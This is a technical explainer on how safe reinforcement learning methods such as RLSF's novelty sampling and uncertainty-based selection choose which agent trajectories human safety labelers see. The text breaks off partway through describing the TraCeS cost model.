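# Choosing which agent behaviors to show human safety labelers

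## What labelers are asked, and why someone must choose

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward behavior that earned more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or risk, and sets a limit on it. For many tasks, nobody can write the cost as a formula. For example, whether a self-driving car is overtaking riskily depends on the traffic, the weather and partly on the passenger. A person watching a recording can usually still tell, so researchers ask people to label samples of the agent's behavior safe or unsafe. They then use the labels to fit a cost model, a learned function that predicts the label for behavior nobody has judged.

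An agent in training may run through thousands of episodes of a thousand steps each. People cannot judge all of that, so most of it never reaches a labeler (the person, or the script standing in for one, who judges the behavior). Some rule has to choose what the labeler sees, and that rule affects how much labeling the project needs and which dangers the cost model learns about.

### The training loop

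A typical version of the procedure comes from Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. It runs in rounds:

1. The agent follows its current policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state, for a fixed number of episodes. Each episode leaves a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions.
2. A selection rule picks some of the new trajectories.
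3. The labeler judges them, and the labels join all earlier ones.
4. The training program refits the cost model to the whole collection.
5. The cost model assigns a cost to every new trajectory, labeled or not, and the program updates the policy to earn more reward while keeping predicted cost under the limit.
6. The changed policy produces new behavior, and the next round begins.

Each label has a large effect because step 5 uses a few hundred of them to score everything the agent does. Labeling waits until the agent has stopped acting, since a car in traffic, for example, cannot stop to wait for a label. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) also delays labeling in its running example, a vacuum-cleaning robot that should stay off the stairs.

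The formal basis for step 5 is the constrained Markov decision process, on which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, build their account of the whole field. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le c_{\max}$$

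Here r and c are the reward and the cost of taking action a in state s at step t, γ is a discount that can make later steps count for less, and the expectation averages over episodes. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost at or below c_max. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it and still have some very bad episodes, unless c_max is zero and costs are never negative.

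Methods differ in how much of this they assume is known. Chirra and colleagues assume that the designer knows c_max and learn only c. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) does not require either to be known. It replaces the cost limit with a required success rate, set so that at least 90% of trajectories should be acceptable.

### State, segment or whole trajectory

A query is a request for one judgment about a single state, a segment (a contiguous stretch of a trajectory) or a whole trajectory. Low and colleagues illustrate the difference with a driving example. A car may have to leave its lane to avoid a pothole, which is fine at low speed, but the same deviation is not acceptable at high speed on a clear road. One recorded drive could contain both a slow swerve around a pothole in the second minute and a fast drift over the line in the seventh.

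A state query shows the labeler one moment and the action taken there. If the labeler calls the drift unsafe, the cost model learns exactly which state and action that label applies to. Bennett and colleagues use state queries. These are the easiest to learn from, but Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find such fine-grained judgments tedious or impractical, while longer stretches give them more context. For example, a single frame of the swerve might not show the pothole.

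A segment query might cover the ten seconds around the drift. Chirra and colleagues tell the labeler to call a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. They argue that counting unsafe states or relying on personal judgment would produce inconsistent answers. Under this rule, "safe" means that every state in the segment was safe, while "unsafe" means only that at least one state was unsafe, without identifying which.

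In a trajectory query, the labeler gives one verdict for the whole drive, so a harmless swerve gets the same label as a dangerous drift in the same drive. Extra verdicts at checkpoints can narrow down where the violation began. Low and colleagues point out that if a drive is still acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the first violation lies in steps 21 to 40.

A verdict's meaning also depends on the instructions the labeler was given. In the benchmark tasks of Low and colleagues, a trajectory passes if its total cost stays within a tolerance, so small lapses are allowed until their sum exceeds that limit. Under this rule, "acceptable" does not mean that every state in the trajectory was acceptable, and a rejected trajectory may contain no single serious lapse.

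Turning labels for whole segments into a cost for each state is the credit assignment problem. Chirra and colleagues simplify it by giving every state the label of its segment and training an ordinary classifier on the result. An unsafe state always receives the right label. A safe state can receive either label, depending on the other states in the segment, and the ideal classifier's output for it is the share of its labeled appearances that were in safe segments. If that share is below one half, the cost model marks the state unsafe. The pothole swerve would therefore be marked unsafe if it appeared mostly in drives that went wrong at some other point.

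Coarse labels can still be useful. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) describes a filter that learns from trajectory labels to pick safe trajectories out of recorded data for an agent to imitate. Two hundred labels on thousand-step trajectories yielded roughly 200,000 weakly labeled states. Cutting the number of states per trajectory a hundredfold raised the unsafe share of the filter's picks only from 0.29 to 0.35. The paper attributes this to the simulated environments, where a few simple, easily separated features of the state determine safety. I don't expect driving to be that simple, because whether a maneuver is safe depends on speed, weather and what lies ahead.

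The right segment length depends on the task. Chirra and colleagues asked about whole episodes in their simpler environments, and about single steps in tasks where the agent brushes past small obstacles for an instant. They also used single steps in a driving simulator, because the untrained policy drove so badly that labelers would have marked every long segment unsafe, and the cost model can't learn anything from labels that are all the same.

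### Choosing from the pool

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses which examples to have labeled. Its premise is that an algorithm can reach greater accuracy with fewer labels if it chooses its own examples (Settles 2009, *Active Learning Literature Survey*). In the most common arrangement, the algorithm ranks a whole pool of unlabeled candidates, sends the top ones to the labeler, retrains and repeats (IEEE, *Active learning*). The ranking formula is called the selection rule, or acquisition function.

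For an agent in training, the pool is usually the agent's recent behavior. Bennett and colleagues allow queries only about states the agent has already observed, because states are often things like camera images, which can't all be listed in advance. The pool can be as small as one episode. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent reviews each episode when it ends and asks only about the state-action pairs it is least sure of.

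*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) formally defines the best strategy for spending a budget of B reward labels as the one whose labels lead to the policy with the highest return. The definition does not include the accuracy of the learned model. Applying the same idea to safety, we can judge a selection rule by how much reward the final policy earns and how much true cost it incurs.

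For a single query, the corresponding quantity is the expected value of information. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines it as the expected utility of the best decision after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best decision now. Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow truck, and the cost model gives even odds that overtaking is safe. A safe overtake is worth 10, an unsafe one −30, and staying put 4. Without a label, the car should stay put, because overtaking averages −10. With a label, it overtakes when that is safe and stays put otherwise, which averages 7, so the label is worth 3. If staying put were worth 12, the label would be worth nothing, because the car should stay put whatever the answer, even though the safety of overtaking would be just as uncertain.

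Doing this calculation for a real agent means taking every candidate query and every possible answer, refitting the cost model each time, and working out the best policy that follows. Labels also interact. A second verdict on a nearly identical overtake adds little to the first, so an ideal rule would have to value whole sets or sequences of queries. Krause and Guestrin (2014) proved in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that computing such values is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as a class of counting problems with no known fast algorithm. This holds even in Naive Bayes models, which are among the simplest probabilistic models. Optimizing the choice of observations is harder still, even in networks without loops. These worst-case results leave room for decent approximations, but a neural cost model coupled to a learning agent is probably not an easy case.

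In practice, researchers choose queries by approximations of the ideal rule. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fitted reward models to people's comparisons of short clips. It named the expected value of information as the ideal basis for choosing clips, but used the clips on which several reward models disagreed most. The paper called this "a crude approximation" and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for the same kind of training, also treats finding optimal queries as intractable and compares substitutes. For safety labels, the substitutes score behavior by how unfamiliar it is, how uncertain the cost model is about it, whether rival safety rules disagree on it, or how much harm a mistake would do. Kaufmann and colleagues add practical considerations, such as whether a person can answer a query easily and whether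 the queries in a batch repeat one another. They regard which rule suits which task as an open question.

### Doubt that labels can remove

Most of these rules request labels where the cost model is uncertain, and that uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If the cost model has no labels from fog, its prediction for a foggy overtake is a guess, and a handful of labels from fog would help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in what is being predicted. If careful labelers split evenly over a moderately quick lane change, a hundred more labels will confirm the split but leave the next verdict just as hard to predict. A selection rule that cannot distinguish the two kinds may use all its labels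 on the lane change and request none from fog.

The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the set-up. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) observes that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. If labelers disagree because half of them assumed a wet road, recording the road surface makes irreducible uncertainty reducible. The unit of query also matters. If a safe state sometimes inherits an "unsafe" label from its segment, the cost model is uncertain about that state. More labels on segments of the same length may not resolve the uncertainty, but asking labelers about the state on its own would.

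### Missed dangers and false alarms

A cost model can mistake unsafe behavior for safe or safe behavior for unsafe. The first error lets the agent do harm while the training metrics look fine. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, show how it can arise even when every label is correct. They study cost models fitted to safe/unsafe labels and to comparisons, in which people say which of two trajectories is better. Such a model can rank every trajectory correctly and still estimate the costs wrongly. True costs tend to have a long upper tail, because one collision often leads to more trouble, and a model that misses the tail underestimates the average cost. The policy then appears to satisfy the cost limit when it does not. Their remedy requires unsafe trajectories to score above the threshold by a margin, which spreads the learned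 costs further upward.

The segment shortcut of Chirra and colleagues errs in the other direction. In their analysis, the ideal cost model never misses an unsafe state but sometimes classifies a safe one as unsafe. Predicted cost is therefore never lower than true cost, so a policy whose predicted cost is within the limit is also within it on true cost. However, the proof assumes that the labels cover every state, and selection is needed because they will not. False alarms can also lower the agent's return. On one circle-driving task, where the overestimate was comparatively large, the agent averaged a return of 9.37, against 14.34 for the best run of an agent trained on the true cost function, though comparing an average with a best run is harsh. Loosening the limit by a constant improved the results, at the risk of losing the guarantee.

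The two errors also differ in how they get corrected. A false alarm steers the agent away from a safe behavior, so the agent stops producing the evidence that would correct the error. If a missed danger earns high reward, the agent is drawn to it and produces plenty of evidence, but that evidence helps only if the selection rule picks it for labeling.

### Why the pool will not hold still

In standard active learning, the pool is a fixed set of examples, such as photographs or documents. Here, Kaufmann and colleagues note, the agent influences which data exist as well as which data get labels. Each update to the policy changes the behavior in the next pool, so a cost model that was accurate last week may be applied to driving unlike any in its training data. This is also a problem for theory. Bennett and colleagues point out that existing analyses bound the number of labels for a fixed distribution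 of examples, while an agent's distribution may change every episode.

Unsafe behavior may also be rare, and successful training makes it rarer. If one trajectory in 500 is unsafe, a labeler who reviews 200 chosen at random will see no unsafe ones about two times in three. Early in training, safe behavior can be the rare kind instead, as it was in the driving simulator.

Labels also affect the agent's behavior. A wrong label on an overtake can change how the agent drives, and so which overtakes there are to label next, whereas a wrong label on a photograph of a cat doesn't change the other photographs. Labels can also be wasted on judging the safety of places that the agent, as currently trained, will never visit.

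### Scripts in place of people

Most experiments on these methods involve no people, or very few. Chirra and colleagues used an automated script that answers by looking up the environment's true cost function. Low and colleagues also built their accept/reject labels from the true cost, but hid that cost from the learning method. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that simulated feedback is so common because real labelers need a suitable interface, answer with a delay, and vary in reliability. An experimenter who has the true cost function can also count every danger the cost model missed, which would otherwise be impossible.

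But a plain script applies the same standard to every query and treats no lane change as ambiguous. This removes most of the aleatoric uncertainty, and with it one of the main ways a selection rule can waste labels. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback is often noisier than their simulation and call for experiments with real subjects. Low and colleagues went further than most by testing deliberately corrupted labels and running one small study with a human labeler.

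## Novelty: showing behavior with unfamiliar states

Novelty sampling shows the labeler behavior that contains states unlike any labeled so far. It requires only a record of what the labeler has already judged, not an estimate of the cost model's uncertainty. Chirra and colleagues chose it for their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF, NeurIPS 2024), partly for practical reasons. A neural network's confidence is often a poor guide to its accuracy, and the usual remedy, training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, multiplies the computation needed for training.

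### From novel states to novel trajectories

RLSF keeps a count for each kind of state, and every count starts at zero. At the end of a round, the program takes the new trajectories one at a time:

1. It looks up how often each state in the trajectory has appeared in behavior the labeler has judged. A state with a count of zero is novel.
2. If the trajectory has at least e novel states, where e is a threshold the designer sets, the labeler sees it.
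3. The labeler watches the whole trajectory and then judges every segment of it, including segments made up entirely of familiar states.
4. The program raises the count of every state in that trajectory and moves on to the next one.

Because the counts rise after each query, the rule also removes near-copies within a round. If ten drives contain the same new overtake, the labeler sees the first, and the other nine no longer look new.

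Line 8 of the published algorithm has a misprint. It classifies a trajectory as novel if e of its states have a count greater than zero, whereas the text requires a count of zero. Only the text's version can work, because under the printed line no trajectory would qualify at the start, so the labeler would never see any and the counts would stay at zero.

Chirra and colleagues relate the threshold to edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. If a trajectory has e states that appear in no labeled trajectory, turning it into any labeled trajectory takes at least e edits, because each new state must be deleted or replaced. But a large edit distance doesn't imply many new states. A drive that weaves between two lanes ten times may be far from every labeled drive and still contain only familiar states, so the labeler would not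 see it.

A higher e saves labeling effort but can hide short, dangerous events. With e at 20, a thousand-step drive with 19 new states goes unlabeled, whether those states are a slightly different line through a bend or a near-collision. A skipped drive does not update the counts, so its new states still count as new next time. However, an event that always takes fewer than e steps can reach the labeler only in a drive with enough other new states. The paper's table of settings does not include e.

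The counts don't include actions, so a car that waits behind a truck adds to the same count as a car that pulls out from the same spot. Chirra and colleagues found that counting state-action pairs made performance worse. (The printed sentence is missing a "not", so read literally it means that they adopted the pairs.) They give no reason for the drop, but it may be because pairs are more varied than states, so more behavior looks new and more queries go to harmless variations.

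### Counting states that almost never repeat

A car's position and speed are real numbers, and the exact same combination almost never comes up twice. If the program counted exact states, nearly every state would look novel throughout training. RLSF therefore groups similar states with SimHash, which turns each state into a short code:

$$\phi(s)=\mathrm{sgn}\big(A\,g(s)\big)$$

Here s is the state as a list of d numbers, and g is an optional preprocessing step. A is a table with n rows and d columns of random numbers, drawn once at the start from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying by A gives n numbers, and sgn keeps only the sign of each, which leaves a code of n plus and minus signs. The program counts how often each code occurs.

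For example, a state might be (2, 1), and the table's rows might be (0.5, −1.2), (−0.3, 0.8) and (1.1, 0.4). The state's dot products with the rows are −0.2, 0.2 and 2.6, and their signs give the code − + +. The nearby state (2, 1.1) gets the same code. The state (2, 0.5) gets + − +, so it would count as novel even if the labeler had already judged the other two.

Geometrically, each row of A cuts the space of states in half with a random plane through the origin, and two states share a code if no plane falls between them. One random plane separates two states with probability θ/180, where θ is the angle between them in degrees. The chance that they share all n signs is therefore

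$$\Big(1-\frac{\theta}{180}\Big)^{n}$$

Chirra and colleagues used different code lengths for different tasks. The table applies the formula to four of them.

| Angle between two states | 11 signs (Point Circle) | 16 signs (Goal and Push tasks) | 24 signs (driving) | 64 signs (Biased Pendulum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 10° | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 45° | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

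With 16 signs, two states 10 degrees apart share a code about 40% of the time. The random table determines whether the program treats one as a repeat of the other, and this stays fixed for the whole training run. Longer codes separate more similar states, but they also make the program treat trivial differences as new. To set n well, the designer has to know how big a difference between states matters for safety, which is partly what the designer is collecting labels to learn.

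Earlier research on exploration used SimHash counts to give agents a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. RLSF uses the counts only to choose what the labeler sees, not to reward the agent for visiting new states.

Chirra and colleagues also tried learned features, using autoencoders (networks that compress an input into a few informative numbers) as the step g. This brought no improvement, so they hashed the raw states. Their benchmark observations were already compact, with values such as speed, acceleration and distance to obstacles. Camera images would be a harder test, because a child stepping off the curb changes a small patch of pixels while evening light changes nearly all of them. Codes computed from raw pixels would probably reflect the change in light but not the child, so learned features may matter much more for images.

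### Why unfamiliar behavior should be worth a label

Chirra and colleagues argue that novel trajectories are good to label. Training changes the policy, so the agent keeps reaching states that no labeler has judged. The cost model is prone to errors on states that were absent from its training data. These errors are epistemic, meaning they come from missing data, so labeling the new states can remove them. Chirra and colleagues describe their rule as a new form of uncertainty sampling.

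The policy clearly drifts into new states, and the query counts support this. Each round in these experiments held about 50,000 steps, or fifty trajectories of 1,000 steps. The runs produced hundreds or thousands of novel trajectories, so new states must have kept appearing for many rounds.

Chirra and colleagues tested whether the cost model makes more errors on novel trajectories. After 250,000 training steps, they sorted the trajectories from the next 50,000 steps into novel and familiar ones. Averaged over three training runs, the cost model was less accurate on the novel trajectories.

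This supports the premise, but the accuracy figure doesn't quite measure how well the cost model judges safety. The labels were for whole trajectories, and the model had to predict each state's trajectory label. If a drive is safe for 900 steps and then ends in a crash, a model that correctly calls those 900 states safe is marked wrong on all of them. The model could therefore score worse on novel trajectories if they contain violations more often, even if it judges individual states equally well. The check also comes early in a project whose plots run to 15 million steps, and the gap might widen or close later.

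The cost model can also be less accurate on novel trajectories on average and still get many of them right. In Biased Pendulum, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the only unsafe behavior is letting the cart go too far left. A cost model that has learned where the limit is can correctly judge a combination of tilt and speed it has never seen, so a label on that combination would add nothing.

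A label must affect the agent's later behavior to be worth having, so errors alone don't justify one. Everything is novel at the start of training, so the labeler mostly watches an untrained agent make mistakes. Some of the resulting labels help by marking what the agent should avoid, but others describe failures that training for reward alone would have eliminated.

### Querying that tapers off by itself

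Novelty sampling selects every trajectory that passes a threshold, so nobody has to decide how many to take in each round, as they would with a rule that ranks trajectories. Early on, nearly every trajectory passes. Counts never fall, so a familiar code stays familiar, and as the policy settles, fewer trajectories contain enough new states. Chirra and colleagues plot the falling share of trajectories sent to the labeler for nine benchmark tasks, and in their conference slides they list automatic stopping, once trajectories are no longer novel, as an advantage of the method.

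Querying must eventually stop, because each query makes at least one new code familiar and n signs allow only 2ⁿ codes. For Point Circle, where the agent runs around a circle between two boundaries, n is 11, so there can be at most 2,048 queries. The runs averaged about 890 queries.

This ceiling hardly matters with longer codes. The 24-sign codes for driving allow almost 17 million combinations, so any taper there must come from the agent settling into habits. With the 64-sign codes for Biased Pendulum, most combinations can't occur. If four numbers describe the cart and pole (position, tilt and the speed of each), 64 planes through the origin divide the space into at most 83,456 regions, which is still far more than the number of trajectories in a run.

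Tying queries to the agent's behavior, rather than to a fixed schedule, lets the number of queries rise when the agent does something new. Suppose a driving agent discovers overtaking in round 100. If the number of queries shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round, the labeler sees a hundredth as many trajectories in that round as in the first. Novelty sampling would increase the number of queries again because the overtakes contain new states.

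The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how many labels a run will need, which makes it harder to hire and schedule labelers. A project could cap the number of labels, but the rule only sorts trajectories into novel and familiar. It doesn't rank the novel ones, so a cap would exclude whichever came last.

Querying stops when recent trajectories contain too few new codes, so the fact that it has stopped is also weak evidence of the cost model's quality. Very short codes end querying early, however poor the cost model still is, while very long codes keep it going after the cost model has become accurate. The counts also have to match the labels still in use. If the program deleted old labels but kept their counts, it would treat regions as familiar even though the cost model no longer had any data from them.

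### The comparison with random and entropy selection

Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with random selection and with entropy selection, which picks the trajectories on which the cost model's predictions are most uncertain on average. Random and entropy selection both need a query budget and a schedule, so the researchers tested each with a uniform schedule, which has the same number of queries in every round, and with a decreasing one proportional to 1/t. Each of these four baselines had a budget of 2,000 queries, and novelty sampling produced about 1,950 on average.

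Entropy selection did better than random selection, the decreasing schedule did better than the uniform one, and novelty sampling did better than all of the other four methods. The paper reports this ranking without quantifying the gaps. In a further comparison on Biased Pendulum, novelty sampling made about 3,600 queries while the other methods had budgets of 4,000, so it did not win by using more labels.

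Every result is an average over three seeds, or training runs that differ only in their random numbers. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between seeds, so three runs give only a rough estimate of the average and a poor estimate of the spread. If all five methods were equally good, novelty sampling would still have the best average one time in five. Three runs can be stronger evidence if every run of one method beats every run of another, since the chance of that is 1 in 20 when the two are equally good. The ranking is therefore a reason to take novelty sampling seriously, but weak evidence that it would win on another task.

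The experiment doesn't show why novelty sampling did best, because novelty sampling differs from the other methods in both which trajectories the labeler sees and when. The advantage of the decreasing schedule over the uniform one suggests that timing matters by itself. For example, a uniform schedule would spread 2,000 queries over 300 rounds at about seven per round, while novelty sampling can have every trajectory in the first round labeled. A control that picked trajectories at random, but made as many queries in each round as novelty sampling did, would test whether timing alone explains the advantage.

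The comparison also leaves out ensemble disagreement, which Chirra and colleagues describe as a common way to measure a cost model's uncertainty. They set it aside because training several networks takes substantial resources. But it would probably have been practical in their experiments, because their cost models were small, with one hidden layer of 32 units or two of 64, while the benchmark policies had three layers of 256. Their objection is stronger for a large cost model that reads images.

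RLSF's most striking results come from a different experiment, which gives only limited evidence about selection because the methods it compares also learn differently. On the benchmark tasks, RLSF beat two baseline methods that received feedback on every trajectory. In Point Goal, where the agent must reach a target without hitting obstacles, RLSF averaged a return of 24.65, while the baselines averaged 1.61 and 10.86. Most of that gap could come from how the baselines learn. They push the agent toward trajectories with good labels and away from those with bad ones, without fitting a cost model for individual states. The experiment does show that a selected subset of labels can be enough to get close to the performance of an agent given the true cost, at least on some tasks. In Point Goal, the best runs of two methods given the true cost reached about 26. On Point Push, where the agent must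 also move a block to the target, RLSF averaged only 2.68, while the best runs with the true cost reached 6.00 and 10.84.

The scripted labeler makes the test of selection cleaner, because lucky or careless labeling can't affect a method's results. It also favors novelty sampling. A script makes no mistakes for a second label to correct, so a rule that rarely returns to familiar behavior loses little. If a person wrongly approves a dangerous overtake, the rule counts those states as familiar, just as it would after a correct verdict. The mistake can then be corrected only if the same overtake appears in a later trajectory that qualifies because of other new states.

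Low and colleagues tested their own method with corrupted answers. Rerunning the comparison between novelty, entropy and random selection in the same way would show, without human subjects, whether novelty sampling keeps its lead when verdicts are unreliable.

### Where familiarity misleads

SimHash compares only the directions of states, so it cannot distinguish two states that differ only in length. Doubling every number in a state changes none of the signs in its code, for any random table and any code length. In Biased Pendulum, the cart becomes unsafe at a position of −0.015. Suppose the labeler has judged a state with the cart at −0.010, which is safe. Doubling the position, the tilt and both speeds puts the cart at −0.020, which is unsafe, but the code stays the same, so the program treats the new state as familiar. The optional step g could help by rescaling the numbers and appending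 a constant to each state, so that differences in length become differences in direction.

A milder version of the problem affects speed limits. In three of the benchmark tasks, simulated robots run or hop, and the cost applies when they exceed half the top speed an unconstrained agent reached. Suppose the velocity readings are together ten times as large as the posture readings. If the robot doubles all its velocities while in the same posture, the direction of the state changes by only about 2.8 degrees. With the 15-sign codes used for these tasks, the two states have a 0.79 probability of sharing a code, even though one may be safe and the other well over the limit.

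These collisions did not ruin training. Chirra and colleagues report that in seven of eleven benchmark tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of the best run of an agent trained on the true cost. This is likely because the program selects whole trajectories. A fast run probably has some other states with new codes, and once the run passes the threshold, the labeler judges the whole run, including the fast states that the program classified as familiar.

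Ignoring actions creates a different gap. Suppose the labeler has judged a car waiting behind a truck with traffic coming the other way, and a later policy pulls out from the same position. The starting state is familiar, but the states that follow, in the oncoming lane, are probably new, so the labeler has a good chance of seeing the maneuver. Sudden braking in front of a tailgater is easier to miss. If the car behind stops in time, the states that follow are ordinary, with both cars moving slowly, even though the braking was dangerous. The benchmarks can't reveal this weakness because their costs depend on position, speed, and contact with or distance from obstacles. For the same reason, the finding that state-action counts made performance worse may not hold where the action itself is dangerous.

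A state can also be new in ways that don't matter for safety. In the driving simulator, the state lists the position, heading and speed of every vehicle. A distant car that changes lanes alters the state and can alter the code, even if it doesn't affect whether the agent is driving safely. Heavy traffic produces almost endless variations of this kind, so the labeler could spend hours approving the same careful driving with different cars in the background. Those approvals would add little to what the cost model already predicts.

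Novelty sampling can also conflict with the way RLSF learns from long segments. When a segment is labeled unsafe, its safe states inherit that label. Chirra and colleagues expect correct labels to outnumber these wrong ones given enough samples. That requires labels on the same state from several trajectories, including some safe ones, but novelty sampling is designed to avoid repetition. Suppose the agent's first overtake is safe but is labeled unsafe because the drive ends in a collision. The next drive may contain the same overtake and no collision, but if that drive has too few new states, the labeler never sees it.

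How often this happens depends on how much the selected trajectories overlap. A drive selected for 30 new states at a junction also gets labels for its other 970 states, which may include the overtake. In their slides, Chirra and colleagues state the assumption that each safe state is labeled "safe" at least once. They note that only single-step segments guarantee this, but that longer ones also worked in practice.

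The cost model's predictions can also be least certain in familiar states. In Point Circle, the agent becomes unsafe when it is more than 0.7 from the center line in either direction. Placing that boundary accurately requires labels from just inside and just outside it. States on the two sides can easily share a code, so after one query the program may treat the whole strip around the boundary as known, even if the cost model's predictions there are still uncertain.

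## Uncertainty: showing behavior the cost model cannot decide

Uncertainty sampling uses the cost model's predictions, which novelty sampling ignores, to show the labeler the behavior the model is least certain about. In Point Circle, it would keep selecting behavior from the strip around the boundary, even though novelty sampling may already treat that strip as familiar.

### Three scores with the same ranking

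Let p be the cost model's predicted probability that a state is safe. *D-CALM* (Hassan and Alikhani, 2023), a paper about choosing which texts to label, lists three common ways to score uncertainty. The table gives their two-class forms, with entropy in nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

| Score | Formula for two classes | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.95 | Query the state with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
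| Least confidence | 1 − max(p, 1 − p) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | the highest score |
| Margin | 2 max(p, 1 − p) − 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 | the lowest score |
| Entropy | −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.20 | the highest score |

Least confidence is the probability that the most likely label is wrong. Margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, and entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all labels. The three measures can rank examples differently when there are three or more classes. With two classes, each measure depends only on how far p is from ½, so all three rank single states in the same order, as Hassan and Alikhani note.

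The cost model classifies a state as unsafe when p is below ½, so its predicted boundary is where p equals ½, which is also where uncertainty is highest. But a state can have p near ½ without being physically close to the boundary, since a barely trained model may output values around ½ almost everywhere. If the model has learned a sharp boundary, p may jump from 0.99 to 0.01 between two neighboring positions, so even states right next to the boundary can have p far from ½.

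Asking about behavior near the boundary can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the labeler in Point Circle has approved a distance of 0.5 from the center line and rejected 1.0, so the limit lies between them. If each query is at the midpoint of the remaining interval, ten correct answers shrink the interval from 0.5 to about 0.0005. Ten queries at random points in the original interval would leave an interval of about 0.09 on average. Real cost models depend on many variables, and the agent may not have visited the ideal state to ask about, so the benefit will usually be smaller.

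### From uncertain states to uncertain trajectories

If labelers watch whole trajectories, the selection rule must give each trajectory one score. The entropy baseline in the RLSF experiments averages the entropy of all the steps, which can hide a short event.

Suppose the cost model gives each step a probability p of being safe. In one 1,000-step drive, p is 0.5 for five steps during a tight merge and 0 or 1 for the other 995, so the mean entropy is 5 × 0.693 / 1,000, or about 0.0035. In a second drive, p is 0.95 at every step, so the mean entropy is about 0.20. Averaging therefore picks the second drive, even though the model rates every step of it as safe and is most uncertain about the merge in the first. The first drive would need 287 steps at p = 0.5 to rank higher.

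The average is useful for finding the drive where labeling every step would correct more predictions. If the probabilities are accurate, the cost model calls about 50 unsafe steps safe in the second drive and makes two or three errors in the first. But if the merge determines whether the car crashes, the errors in the first drive may matter more.

Averaging can also make the three scores rank drives differently. Suppose the cost model gives p = 0.5 on half of one drive's steps and is certain on the rest, while it gives p = 0.85 on every step of another. The second drive has the higher mean entropy (0.42 against 0.35), but the first has the higher mean least confidence (0.25 against 0.15).

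The maximum over all steps would pick the merge, which scores 0.69 against 0.20. However, the maximum barely distinguishes between eventful drives. When a car moves from clearly safe to clearly unsafe driving, p falls below ½. If it falls gradually, it will be close to ½ in at least one step, so even an obvious violation can get nearly the highest possible score.

The sum ranks drives of equal length exactly as the average does, but it favors long drives when lengths differ. A 50-step drive that ends in a crash and has p = 0.5 throughout gets a sum of 35, while the 1,000-step drive with p = 0.95 gets 199.

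A compromise is to average only the most uncertain steps. Averaging the top ten gives the merge a score of 0.35 and the other drive 0.20, and no single step decides the result. *GRUET* (2026), which studies AI agents that fix software, proposes some scores based on the highest values and others based on the beginning or end of a run.

Another approach is to predict the verdict on the whole drive. If one unsafe step makes a drive unsafe, and the steps are independent, the probability that the drive is safe is the product of the step probabilities. For the merge, that is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. But the five steps belong to one maneuver and are probably all safe or all unsafe, so the probability is closer to 0.5. For the second drive, the product is practically zero, although every step looks safe. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes both problems for agents built on language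 models. Small errors in step probabilities accumulate over long runs, and dependence between steps can make the product wrong even when each probability is accurate.

The best way to combine uncertainty across steps has varied between experiments with language-model agents. These experiments usually measure AUROC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher uncertainty score than a successful one, where 50% is guessing. In *UMAS* (2026), which studies several models working together, averaging over all rounds reached 74.5%, against 72.7% for the final round alone. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), which studies long tasks such as web research, no way of combining the steps of a finished run did better than the final step's confidence. These results are only indirect evidence about what to label, because the cost model may learn little from a run that will obviously fail.

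### TraCeS: measuring doubt by the spread of a predicted cost

TraCeS, the ICML 2026 method by Low and colleagues, predicts whether a trajectory has stayed acceptable so far. It assumes that violations are irreversible, so once a labeler has rejected the first part of a trajectory, nothing later can make the trajectory acceptable.

After each step t, the cost model (which Low and colleagues call a violation estimator) gives the probability that no violation has happened yet. The credit for step t is the ratio of this probability to the one before it:

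$$\hat P_t^{\Delta}=\frac{\hat P(\text{no violation by step }t)}{\hat P(\text{no violation by step }t-1)},\qquad \hat P(\text{no violation by step }T-1)=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat P_t^{\Delta}$$

For the first step, the denominator is 1. If the probability is 0.9 before a swerve and 0.45 after it, the swerve's credit is 0.5. A credit near 1 means the step added almost no evidence of a violation, even if the trajectory had probably violated the limit already.

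Each credit depends on everything that came before, so multiplying them doesn't require the steps to be independent. Small errors can still compound. If 1,000 credits should all be 1 but come out as 0.999, the product is 0.37. Training counteracts this by fitting the product itself to the labels.

The cost model computes the credits as follows:

1. A small recurrent network reads the current state and action and updates a short numerical summary of the trajectory so far.
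2. A second network compares the summaries before and after the step and outputs two numbers, μ and σ.
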